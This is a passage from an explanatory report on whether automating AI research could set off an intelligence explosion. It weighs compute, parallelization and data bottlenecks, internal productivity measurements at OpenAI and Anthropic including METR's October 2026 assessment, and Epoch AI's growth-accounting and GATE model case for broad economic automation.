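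Another participant replied that compute had also become far cheaper relative to labor, so companies would buy relatively more of it unless the two were perfect complements. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer the critic. With an elasticity below 1, the share of their budgets that companies spend on compute should fall as it gets cheaper, and the critic notes that this doesn't appear to be happening.

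Davidson found the historical argument compelling against the simple model, in which the second input is compute itself, but less so if the second input is near-frontier experiments. The number of such experiments has changed little, and companies have had to spend more on compute just to keep it steady.

The critic also imagined a company with OpenAI's chips, but whose researchers think a tenth as fast and are at best about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. If this company would progress at a tenth of OpenAI's speed, it would be a strange coincidence if better researchers stopped helping at exactly OpenAI's present level. Davidson called this probably the strongest argument against the version with near-frontier experiments. A skeptic could reply that the slower company would have more compute than it could use, while researchers at real companies complain of having too little.

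### Ideas that pay off only in large models

Even if researchers could test every idea with little compute, some ideas would bring large gains only in large training runs. Anson Ho of Epoch AI explains this in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), using the example of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM in training runs of 10^15 arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much compute. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations, roughly the scale of recent frontier models in the paper's data, gives a gain of more than 20,000 times.

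Most of that gain came from two changes, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. A developer that adopted both and then only bought more chips would have seemed to make rapid algorithmic progress for years. If its training runs had stayed the same size, the changes would have produced only a one-time gain.

This affects the estimates of r, the returns to research, because they include some progress that came from larger training runs rather than from researchers. Forethought accepts this, and says that if algorithms would have improved only half as fast with constant training compute, r would be half as large, which "could very plausibly block" a software intelligence explosion. Davidson and Houlden's final estimate of 1.2 already includes a reduction for a related reason, but a slightly larger reduction would bring it below 1.

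Ho is cautious about the size of the effect. The comparison extends results from small experiments across about five orders of magnitude. It also implies that algorithms improve by a factor of 2.23 a year, while his best guess for all software progress is a factor of about 10. In the year before he wrote, models had improved without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily. Developers now filter web text, have models write training examples and pay for practice tasks that a program can score. Distillation can save even more compute. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, although someone first had to train the original. If better data accounts for most software progress, automated researchers might keep improving models without larger training runs.

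The forecasts also depend heavily on the speed of software progress. Ho's 80% range is 2 to 50 times a year, while earlier estimates of r assumed about 3. In the model in Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, AI has to take over a growing share of research tasks and also do more work per chip. If the share stops growing, the tasks left to people delay the rest. If the work per chip stops growing, the developer has to spread a fixed amount of AI labor over more tasks.

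An explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The share ranged from zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. The model includes only the chips that run automated researchers, so a shortage of chips for experiments or training would probably lower the 49% figure.

Ho concludes that compute bottlenecks are probably strong but don't rule out an explosion. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain from software within a year at about 15%. Davidson put the chance of a gain that large at between 10% and 40%, so their estimates are much closer than one would expect from their arguments.

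### Whether millions of researchers can work at once

Besides chips, the difficulty of doing research in parallel could limit the research loop. Trammell (2026) contrasts production with research in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. If a manufacturer doubles all its inputs, it can at least double its output by building a second, identical factory. But a second research team that makes the same discovery as the first adds nothing. More researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

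Most models allow for some duplication of work but set no limit on how far adding researchers can speed up research. In Davidson and Houlden's central case, 30 times as many researchers make research 2.8 times as fast, and another thirtyfold increase multiplies the speed by 2.8 again.

Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers can double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes using today's tools. They have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds.

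He therefore adds another input, parallelization technology, which means the tools and methods that let many researchers work together, such as Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. Useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for combining their work.

Some of the delay comes from work that has to be done in order. Each step of a training run depends on the steps before it, so faster chips would shorten a run, but extra chips only allow more runs at once. If a line of research needs ten week-long experiments, and each depends on the result of the last, it takes ten weeks however many researchers work on it.

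Coordination is a further limit. A million automated researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and spread out across promising directions. They have some advantages over people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and records immediately. Trammell expects this to bring a large but one-time jump. Copies of a model also tend to share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, though developers could eventually train AI researchers to differ more in their thinking than people do.

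How automation affects research progress depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the growth in research effort, the usual forecasts hold. If it improves more slowly than research effort grows, but faster than the technology being researched, progress accelerates later and less steeply. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate.

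Trammell still thinks that automated R&D will probably lead to an explosion. He argues that past data can't show whether or when this will happen, because hardly anyone has studied how well research can be divided among many workers. One test would give increasingly large groups of AI agents a fixed amount of time to speed up the training of a small language model. The limit would be the group size at which adding more agents stopped helping, and repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast that limit moves.

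### Whether data would run out

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a policy paper, lists slow growth in data and in compute as possible limits on software progress. Forethought concluded that a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion but wouldn't stop it from accelerating.

Forethought worries least about the amount of data. Developers can reuse the same data in every experiment, and better software lets a model learn the same amount from less data.

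Data quality is a more serious problem. Today developers can pay experts to demonstrate their work, or they can build practice tasks from human-written software. Once AI is better than the experts, neither source is good enough. AI then has to produce better examples itself by thinking for longer, or set problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. Both take compute, so part of the data problem would become a compute problem.

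AI could also be worse at using methods it invents than methods people invented. Today's models understand the Transformer because they learned from millions of articles, tutorials and programs that use it. If an automated researcher invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and current models need far more examples to learn from than people do. Developers can generate material about each new method, but this takes resources.

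Forethought argues that these handicaps slow every stage by about the same proportion. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to become superintelligent. If a shortage of data makes each stage 50% longer, the stages take six months and one and a half months, so progress still accelerates. Forethought would be surprised if such problems more than doubled the total time.

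The conclusion depends on the handicap staying constant. In this example, the handicap could grow a lot without ending the acceleration, because the second stage is so short. But in Davidson and Houlden's median case, each doubling of software efficiency takes only about 3% less time than the one before. If data problems made each doubling a little over 3% harder than the last, progress would stop accelerating.

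A shortage of data could also delay the start of the research loop, since developers have plenty of code to train on but few records of good research judgment. After an intelligence explosion, AI would still have to learn ordinary jobs. Forethought calculates that 1,000 people in an occupation could record about 300 years of experience in four months, but companies may refuse to share their data. Until they share it, a developer could be far ahead in AI research without being able to automate much other work.

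### Where the research loop would have to run

If none of these limits slows the loop, a developer could pull far ahead with the chips it has when it automates its research. Income from customers would matter mainly for reaching that point. If coordination is the limit, more chips would add little beyond some point, and the advantage would go to the developer with the best methods for organizing AI researchers. A rival with more money couldn't simply buy the time that a series of experiments takes.

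Ideas that help more at larger scale favor whoever can afford the largest training runs, even if everyone knows the ideas. In the experiments Ho describes, copying the Transformer would have given a small developer a 6.3-fold gain and a developer with 30 times as much compute a 26-fold gain.

A shortage of compute for experiments would change the loop most. When thinking is abundant, the formula reduces to Y = α^(1/ρ) × K, so the pace of research (Y) is proportional to the compute for experiments (K). Suppose the elasticity is 0.7 and developer A automates its research six months before developer B, but B has three times as much compute for experiments. A's software improves at five times today's pace, so by the time B automates its research, A has made 30 months of progress at today's pace. B's software then improves at 15 times today's pace, and B catches up in three months. This calculation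 leaves out that new ideas get harder to find, which would slow A first because it is further ahead.

Under those conditions, A can't protect its lead by adding automated researchers. It needs more chips, money from customers or investors to buy them, and AI deployed in the industries that make them, so its research loop would depend on the wider economy.

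## What measurements inside AI companies show

Any shortage of chips or good judgment that holds back automated research should show up first inside the companies that use AI most heavily. OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures in 2026 on their own research, and METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic estimating how much faster the company's models were improving.

### How much work OpenAI hands to agents

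OpenAI's researchers use coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct programs with little supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) compares how long these agents ran with how long people in the research organization worked. Until June, the agents' total was lower. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor.

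Agent-workdays can overstate how much skilled work gets done, because an agent can run all night on a mistaken idea, and a researcher can start four agents and use the results of one. Spending figures have the same weakness. In August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day by November. These numbers measure how much AI goes into research, and research output may grow much more slowly.

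The number of experiments researchers run is a closer proxy for research results. At OpenAI, the number per active experimenter rose through 2026, and in August it was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI also had much more compute than in 2025, so its researchers might have run more experiments even without better agents.

OpenAI also sorted the text that its agents produced by type of research work, from deciding what to study to communicating the results. Every category grew between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. Researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for support, and one team stopped holding help sessions. High-level planning remained a tiny share of the agents' output. That share may understate their role in planning, because choosing an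 experiment takes far fewer words than programming it. But OpenAI reports that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

OpenAI announced in the same report that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI system judged whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and OpenAI counted only tasks with a clear outcome.

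OpenAI updated these figures in November in its second *Research acceleration* report, *The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

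The rise since March is large, but it depends on which tasks researchers delegated. It understates the agents' improvement if researchers gave them harder work as they came to trust them, and overstates it if researchers learned which tasks agents do well and delegated more of those. The rates also leave out work that nobody delegates, which probably includes many of the hardest decisions. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and to become the main limits on progress.

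### From eight times as much code to researcher output

Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per person per day into the company's shared codebase as they did in 2021–2024. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR used this figure to calculate how much faster researchers would have to do everything, including thinking, reading and talking to colleagues, to match the help they get from AI. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before.

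The simplest version of the calculation divides a researcher's work into code and everything else:

Y = c^β × o^(1 − β)

Y is the researcher's output, c is the amount of code, o is the amount of other work, and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the median answer of people he asked. If code grows eightfold and AI doesn't help with anything else, output grows by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

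This formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work. One would expect a lower elasticity to shrink the result a great deal, since extra code is worth little if researchers have no time to think about what to do with it. Kwa found that it hardly matters:

| Elasticity | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
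| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If code and other work replace each other poorly, researchers should move their time away from coding as it gets faster. Producing eight times as much code would then require AI to make each hour of coding 23 times as productive, and a speedup that large frees a lot of time for other work. If the two replace each other easily, a much smaller speedup is enough, because researchers then spend most of their day coding. Overall output is nearly the same in both cases, partly because eight happens to be close to 7.4, the approximate growth factor in code output at which the result depends least on how easily the two replace each other (the elasticity of substitution).

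The result is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa keeps fixed. Instead of 2.83, the simple formula gives 1.9 if researchers spent 30% of their time coding before AI, and 4.3 if they spent 70%.

The eightfold increase may also overstate the growth in useful code. AI probably speeds up routine code more than important code, and allowing for this lowers the estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI also tends to write longer programs. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. With a middle value of 1.83, Anthropic's real increase in code would be 4.4-fold, and researcher output would have about doubled. Staff may also write programs they would never have bothered to write by hand, or spend more time coding because it has become more fun. Kwa considers 2.5 a reasonable central estimate. It assumes no help from AI outside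 coding, so the true figure could be higher.

Kwa's colleague Nate Rush also finds a doubling plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on a single measure. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and about half of the code has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold, and the simple formula gives 1.6. Rush is also unsure whose code Anthropic counts. The company divides by the number of people who contributed code in the past twelve months, so the average could change if different people start writing code. These objections seem strong enough to cast doubt on Kwa's lower bound of 2, though 1.6 would still be a substantial gain.

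### Why companies can't just ask their researchers

Anthropic's staff put the gain higher. In a March 2026 survey, the median employee reported producing four times as much with AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that staff who voted with emoji in informal Slack polls in October said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

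METR has good reason to distrust such answers. In its early-2025 trial, it randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, and found that the company's staff survey offered little evidence because it had few participants, coarse answer options and leading framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research later asked the company to disclose the exact question behind the fourfold figure and how long staff had spent answering it.

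METR (2026) reported in February that its randomized trial of how much AI speeds up developers no longer gave reliable results. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured speedup too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. METR thought AI probably helped developers more than it had a year earlier, but its data were very weak evidence of how much more.

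### METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress

An outside evaluator can avoid some of these problems by measuring how quickly a company's models improve. METR did this at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

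The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not in the choice of models or method. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

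METR is confident that training compute didn't grow faster, so it rules that out as the cause. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but says this estimate is subjective. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR in an interview that programming a single idea used to take one or two days, so staff skipped some experiments, and that with AI they now test far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. AI could not yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of training, though staff described early signs that it might soon.

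A simpler explanation is that Anthropic adopted a powerful training method later than OpenAI did. The method, reinforcement learning, rewards models for correct answers and so teaches them to work through problems at length. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four capability measures, apparently because of these reasoning models, which improve two to three times as fast as others. According to nostalgebraist, in the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed when it introduced reasoning models in 2024, before AI agents were good enough to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's progress sped up by about the same factor a year later. If the cause was the same, Anthropic's speedup is not evidence that AI speeds up AI research.

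This fits the public data well. After the change, the scores of both companies' models rose along a roughly straight line, as expected from a single change of method. A research loop that strengthens itself should make the line curve upward. But a straight line doesn't rule out a growing contribution from AI, because new ideas get harder to find and a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep up a faster pace. The data can also support a mixed explanation. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) fits the same scores about as well with a one-time jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before.

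Readers can't see the METR evidence that might settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the material could help other developers go faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered. It accepted no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and other work.

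METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). If that is right, the number of experiments Anthropic can run isn't yet close to limiting its progress. However, Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether METR saw evidence that experiments were plentiful or only saw no evidence of a shortage.

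Anthropic's public statements have been less alarming than its private ones. In August it told the public that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version of the report gave a central estimate just below a factor of two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a factor above two plausible. The evaluator METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

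### The fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI has released a different measure of progress, its models' pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on a fixed sample of the company's own code.

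In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At these rates, loss fell by less than 0.1 between 2022 and early 2026 and by about 0.12 in the following nine months.

Steady growth in training compute can't easily explain such a break. Loss usually falls as a power of effective compute, so each tenfold increase brings a slightly smaller improvement than the last. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year until 2026, a sevenfold faster fall in loss would require it to grow at least ten-million-fold a year, which chips alone could not supply.

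But the growth may not have been steady. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. A model known as Spud, finished around March 2026, then combined two years of research, and OpenAI could quickly run larger training runs on compute it hadn't been able to use well before. The slow progress before 2026 would make the later progress look more dramatic, so the data could show a sharp break without a lasting change of pace. Spread evenly over the whole period since 2022, the fall comes to about 0.045 a year, only twice the earlier rate. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but treats it as the default explanation.

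The published chart plots loss against each model's release date but omits training compute, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from larger training runs, better algorithms or better data. One METR employee, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. METR's confidence that training compute didn't grow faster applies only to Anthropic, not to OpenAI. More compute could plausibly explain a large part of the break, and people might have developed the better algorithms in 2024 and 2025.

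A sevenfold faster fall in loss also doesn't mean that AI became more capable seven times as fast. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which also contains Anthropic's loss curve, explains that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes this gap largely to reinforcement learning.

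General capability indexes don't have the same break as OpenAI's loss. METR researchers suggested in December that this mismatch could arise because models differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note. The mismatch could also arise because the sample consists only of OpenAI's code, on which newer models may have improved more than on other text. The indexes have problems too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

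### Tasks automated, researcher output and the pace of progress

AI can do a large share of research tasks without raising output by nearly as much. If agents did half of a researcher's work instantly and the other half took as long as before, the researcher would produce twice as much. With 90% of the work automated, output would grow tenfold, so the last tasks to be automated matter more than the first. OpenAI's 46% can't be used in this calculation because it is a success rate for tasks of a certain length that researchers chose to delegate, not the share of all research that AI does.

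Progress speeds up by even less than researcher output, because research also needs compute for experiments. Kwa uses a formula suggested by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute stays the same, a 2.5-fold increase in output, Kwa's central estimate, makes research about 1.65 times as fast. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that the effect of AI was well short of a doubling. Anthropic also said that most of the gain was in engineering rather than research judgment.

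If algorithms account for half of AI progress, improving them 1.65 times as fast makes overall progress about 1.3 times as fast. That 1.3 is at the bottom of the range METR would have found unsurprising, and well below its central estimate of 2 times as fast.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in the other direction, from METR's doubling of overall progress to the researcher productivity it would require. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labor and compute for experiments matter equally, researchers then need to be four to nine times as productive. The remaining ideas are harder to find after several months at the faster pace, so Cotra's rough estimate rises to about ten times.

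Kwa's estimate of 2.5 is for spring 2026 and Cotra's estimate of ten is for the autumn, so both could be right if the help from AI grew about fourfold in between. That is possible. Anthropic's code output per person rose from 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025 to eight times by the second quarter of 2026. Staff estimates of their own speedup rose from four times to twelve times between March and October, though staff were asked in different ways in the two polls. But METR's doubling is the average pace since October 2025, when AI helped much less. Later adoption of reasoning training would explain part of that pace even if researchers were not ten times as productive. On the public evidence, AI has likely sped up progress at Anthropic at least modestly, but it is much less certain that AI alone has nearly doubled the pace.

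Competitors can buy some of this advantage because OpenAI and Anthropic sell coding agents to anyone. But the two companies can keep their strongest models for their own research. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. A laboratory with only the public models would be using weaker models for its research, and it would still need its own chips to test the ideas they generate.

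## The growth-accounting case for broad automation

Most of AI's economic value could come from work other than research, even if AI makes research at OpenAI and Anthropic several times faster. Erdil and Barnett of Epoch AI begin their case for this view with growth accounting, which divides past economic growth among its sources, and ask how much of that growth came from research.

### What research contributed to past growth

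Between 1988 and 2022, US labor productivity, the output from an hour of work, grew by about 1.9% a year. About half came from capital deepening, or more equipment per worker. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) contributed about 0.8 percentage points, and research was only one of its causes. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 points to research funded by private companies. Public research added about as much, if the economists Fieldhouse and Mertens are right that it accounts for a quarter of TFP growth.

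| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Capital deepening | About 0.95 | 50% |
| Private research | 0.2 | 10% |
| Public research | 0.2 | 10% |
| Other causes of TFP growth, such as better management and learning on the job | 0.4 | 20% |
| Smaller factors and rounding | About 0.15 | 10% |

Together, the two kinds of research therefore explain about 0.4 percentage points, or a fifth, of the growth in labor productivity. Some of that contribution also depends on laboratories and equipment, so researchers alone account for less than a fifth.

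Erdil and Barnett compare these shares with US spending. Capital deepening contributed about five times as much as private research, and the country invests about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private research. They take the match as a sign that the estimate is about right. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies base their spending on what they expect to earn themselves. They would spend just as little on research if it brought large benefits to everyone else.

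### What more AI labor would add

Past shares don't directly show where AI would be most useful, so Erdil and Barnett compare the elasticities of output with respect to labor and research. The elasticity for labor in the US economy is about 0.6, and they estimate that the elasticity for research is about a fifth of that, or 0.12.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, an influential 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and other economists, assumes that research causes all TFP growth. Erdil and Barnett consider this unsupported, but they calculate that it would raise the elasticity for research only to about 0.3, half that of labor. The table shows how many times larger output would become at each elasticity, with all other inputs held fixed.

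| Increase in the input | Labor (0.6) | Research (0.12) | Research, if it drives all TFP growth (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 10 times | 4 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 100 times | 16 | 1.7 | 4 |

The table compares equal percentage increases, which require very different numbers of AI workers. The United States spends about 20 times as much on all labor as on research labor, so the AI workers needed to expand all labor by 1% could expand research labor by about 20%. Each extra dollar of labor would at first add about four times as much output in research as in ordinary work if the elasticity for research is 0.12, and about ten times as much if it is 0.3. Based on Epoch AI's own figures, the first AI workers might be most useful in research.

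The advantage of using AI labor for research shrinks as that labor becomes plentiful, because each further increase in research adds less. If the elasticities stay constant, output is highest when about a sixth of all labor goes to research, or a third under the rival assumption. Today the share is about a twentieth. This simple calculation overstates the case for research, because it ignores the years before discoveries raise output and credits researchers with the contribution of their equipment. Even with that bias, it assigns most AI labor to ordinary work. Companies left to themselves would do even less research, since much of its benefit goes to others.

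Broad automation could also accelerate growth. Today an economy can build machines much faster than it can add workers, and each extra machine per worker brings a smaller gain. If AI can do the work, the economy can use part of its output to add both machines and AI workers. Doubling both roughly doubles output, so the economy can then add even more of both. Any gain from practice or better methods makes the next round faster. Erdil and Barnett think growth could eventually reach ten times today's rate or more.

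### Which jobs they expected AI to take over first

Erdil and Barnett base their forecast about the order of automation on a different kind of evidence. They took a list of a medical scientist's tasks from O*NET, a US database that ranks each occupation's tasks by importance. They judged that only one of the top five requires nothing more than abstract reasoning. The most important task is following safety procedures with toxic materials. Weighted by importance, reasoning tasks make up about 40% of the job.

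They then had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations into those that needed only abstract reasoning, those that needed complex computer use, and those that required someone to be physically present. Much of the work needed more than abstract reasoning.

An AI with all these skills could already do most routine jobs, so Erdil and Barnett predicted that AI would take over a large share of ordinary work before it fully automated research. They expected the public to live through several disruptive waves of automation before AI greatly sped up growth or medicine, and the whole process to take years or decades.

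The evidence for this forecast is weaker than the growth accounting. The labels are guesses by two researchers and a language model. Epoch AI itself wrote in 2026 that the tasks in O*NET are far too broad for tracking the automation of AI research. The forecast also assumes that AI spreads to jobs roughly in the order it becomes capable of them, but companies could instead concentrate on one job they particularly want to automate.

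### How GATE turns automation into growth

*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) builds the argument about reinvestment into a model of the world economy, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. In the model, investment increases effective compute, which allows more automation, which in turn raises the output available for investment.

At each point in time, the modeled economy spends part of its output on AI chips and on research into better chips and software. Expanding the chip supply quickly costs disproportionately more, since a new chip factory takes about two years to start production. The economy divides its effective compute between training, which widens the range of tasks that AI can do, and inference, which supplies the AI workers who do them.

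With the default settings, AI begins with about 10% of all tasks. Its share starts to rise when the effective compute behind the largest model passes 10^30.5 operations, and it reaches 100% at 10^36.5. Between those points:

f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log₁₀ C − 30.5) / 6

Here f is the share of tasks that AI can do, and C is the effective compute used in training, adjusted upward because a model can do harder tasks with more compute at inference. Each tenfold increase in C adds 15 percentage points to f. The upper threshold comes from comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, and Epoch AI considers values from 10^33 to 10^41 possible.

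Output then depends on labor and capital:

Y = A × N^0.65 × K^0.35

Y is world output, K is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, and A is TFP. N is effective labor, which combines the work of people and AI. Because the elasticity of substitution between tasks is only about 0.6, the tasks that still need people limit the gains from automating the rest, which economists call a Baumol effect. The table covers the extreme case in which AI supplies unlimited labor for the tasks it can do. It shows how many times larger effective labor would be than in an economy without AI.

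| Share of tasks AI can do | Displaced workers can't change tasks | Displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 35 | 345 |

The last tasks to be automated matter most, as they do in automating AI research. But an economy whose effective labor grows even 2.5-fold within a few years is already growing very fast. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth in the GATE model can exceed 20% a year when AI does only 30% of tasks, and passes 30% a year when AI does somewhere between 50% and 70% of them. The world economy has recently grown by about 3% a year on average.

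Potlogea and Ho then made three assumptions less favorable. Decisions about how much to invest in AI research left out much of its benefit, investors put a 50% chance on AI never doing more than 30% of tasks, and workers couldn't switch tasks. With all three changes, growth still reached 12% a year once AI did 40% of tasks, equal to the fastest growth East Asian economies achieved in the twentieth century.

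Some of the model's other results are plainly wrong as forecasts. It puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output, because the world pays its workers around $50 trillion a year and reaching full automation sooner would therefore be worth an enormous sum. Accounting for doubtful investors and the weaker incentive for research lowers the figure only to about 15% of world output, still many times what companies actually spent. Potlogea and Ho suggest that the world may be investing too little in AI, but admit that they can't fully explain the gap. The default settings also give growth of 23% in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely.

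Epoch AI's launch post for its *GATE* model (2025) advises against reading the results as precise predictions. The model is better evidence about how AI could speed up growth than about when. It shows that ordinary bottlenecks between tasks need not prevent very fast growth, provided AI can completely replace people in the tasks it takes over.

### What GATE leaves out

That condition is demanding. In GATE, software can replace a person at any task without a robot, and training data never runs short. The model also doesn't specify which tasks AI will do first, so it doesn't support Erdil and Barnett's predicted order.

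Epoch AI warns that GATE's predictions are probably poor near and after full automation. In the model, training is useful mainly because it lets AI do more human tasks, so training compute falls to zero once AI can do them all. Real developers would probably keep training, since better models might do valuable things that no person can.

In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub praised GATE's treatment of hardware and software but questioned its fixed elasticity between tasks. An AI that at first does routine work for an experienced professional may later supervise or replace that professional, so how well people and AI complement each other would change as AI improves. Golub thinks this could significantly alter the model's results. He also wanted more discussion of new kinds of human work, which could keep people in the economy for longer than GATE allows.

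Two further omissions matter more for the dispute over strategic advantage. GATE holds TFP constant, and AI does no research in the model, although a richer economy can spend more on chip and software research. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that a software intelligence explosion, as usually described, can't happen in GATE. By default, software can become at most 10,000 times as efficient, while Davidson and Houlden's lowest estimate for the research loop is a millionfold gain. GATE can therefore show that broad automation is enough for very fast growth, but not that it contributes more than automated research would.

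The model also omits competition. A single planner makes every investment decision for the whole world to maximize the benefit from consumption. There are no rival developers or countries, so no one in the model can be ahead of another.

### Whether past data undervalue research

The most common objection to the growth accounting is that it misses much of what research contributes. Discoveries benefit companies that didn't pay for them, sometimes decades later, and researchers who duplicate one another's work make research look less productive than it could be. Erdil and Barnett accept that these effects exist but doubt that research explains most growth in total factor productivity (TFP), because TFP also differs between countries and periods for many reasons unrelated to research.

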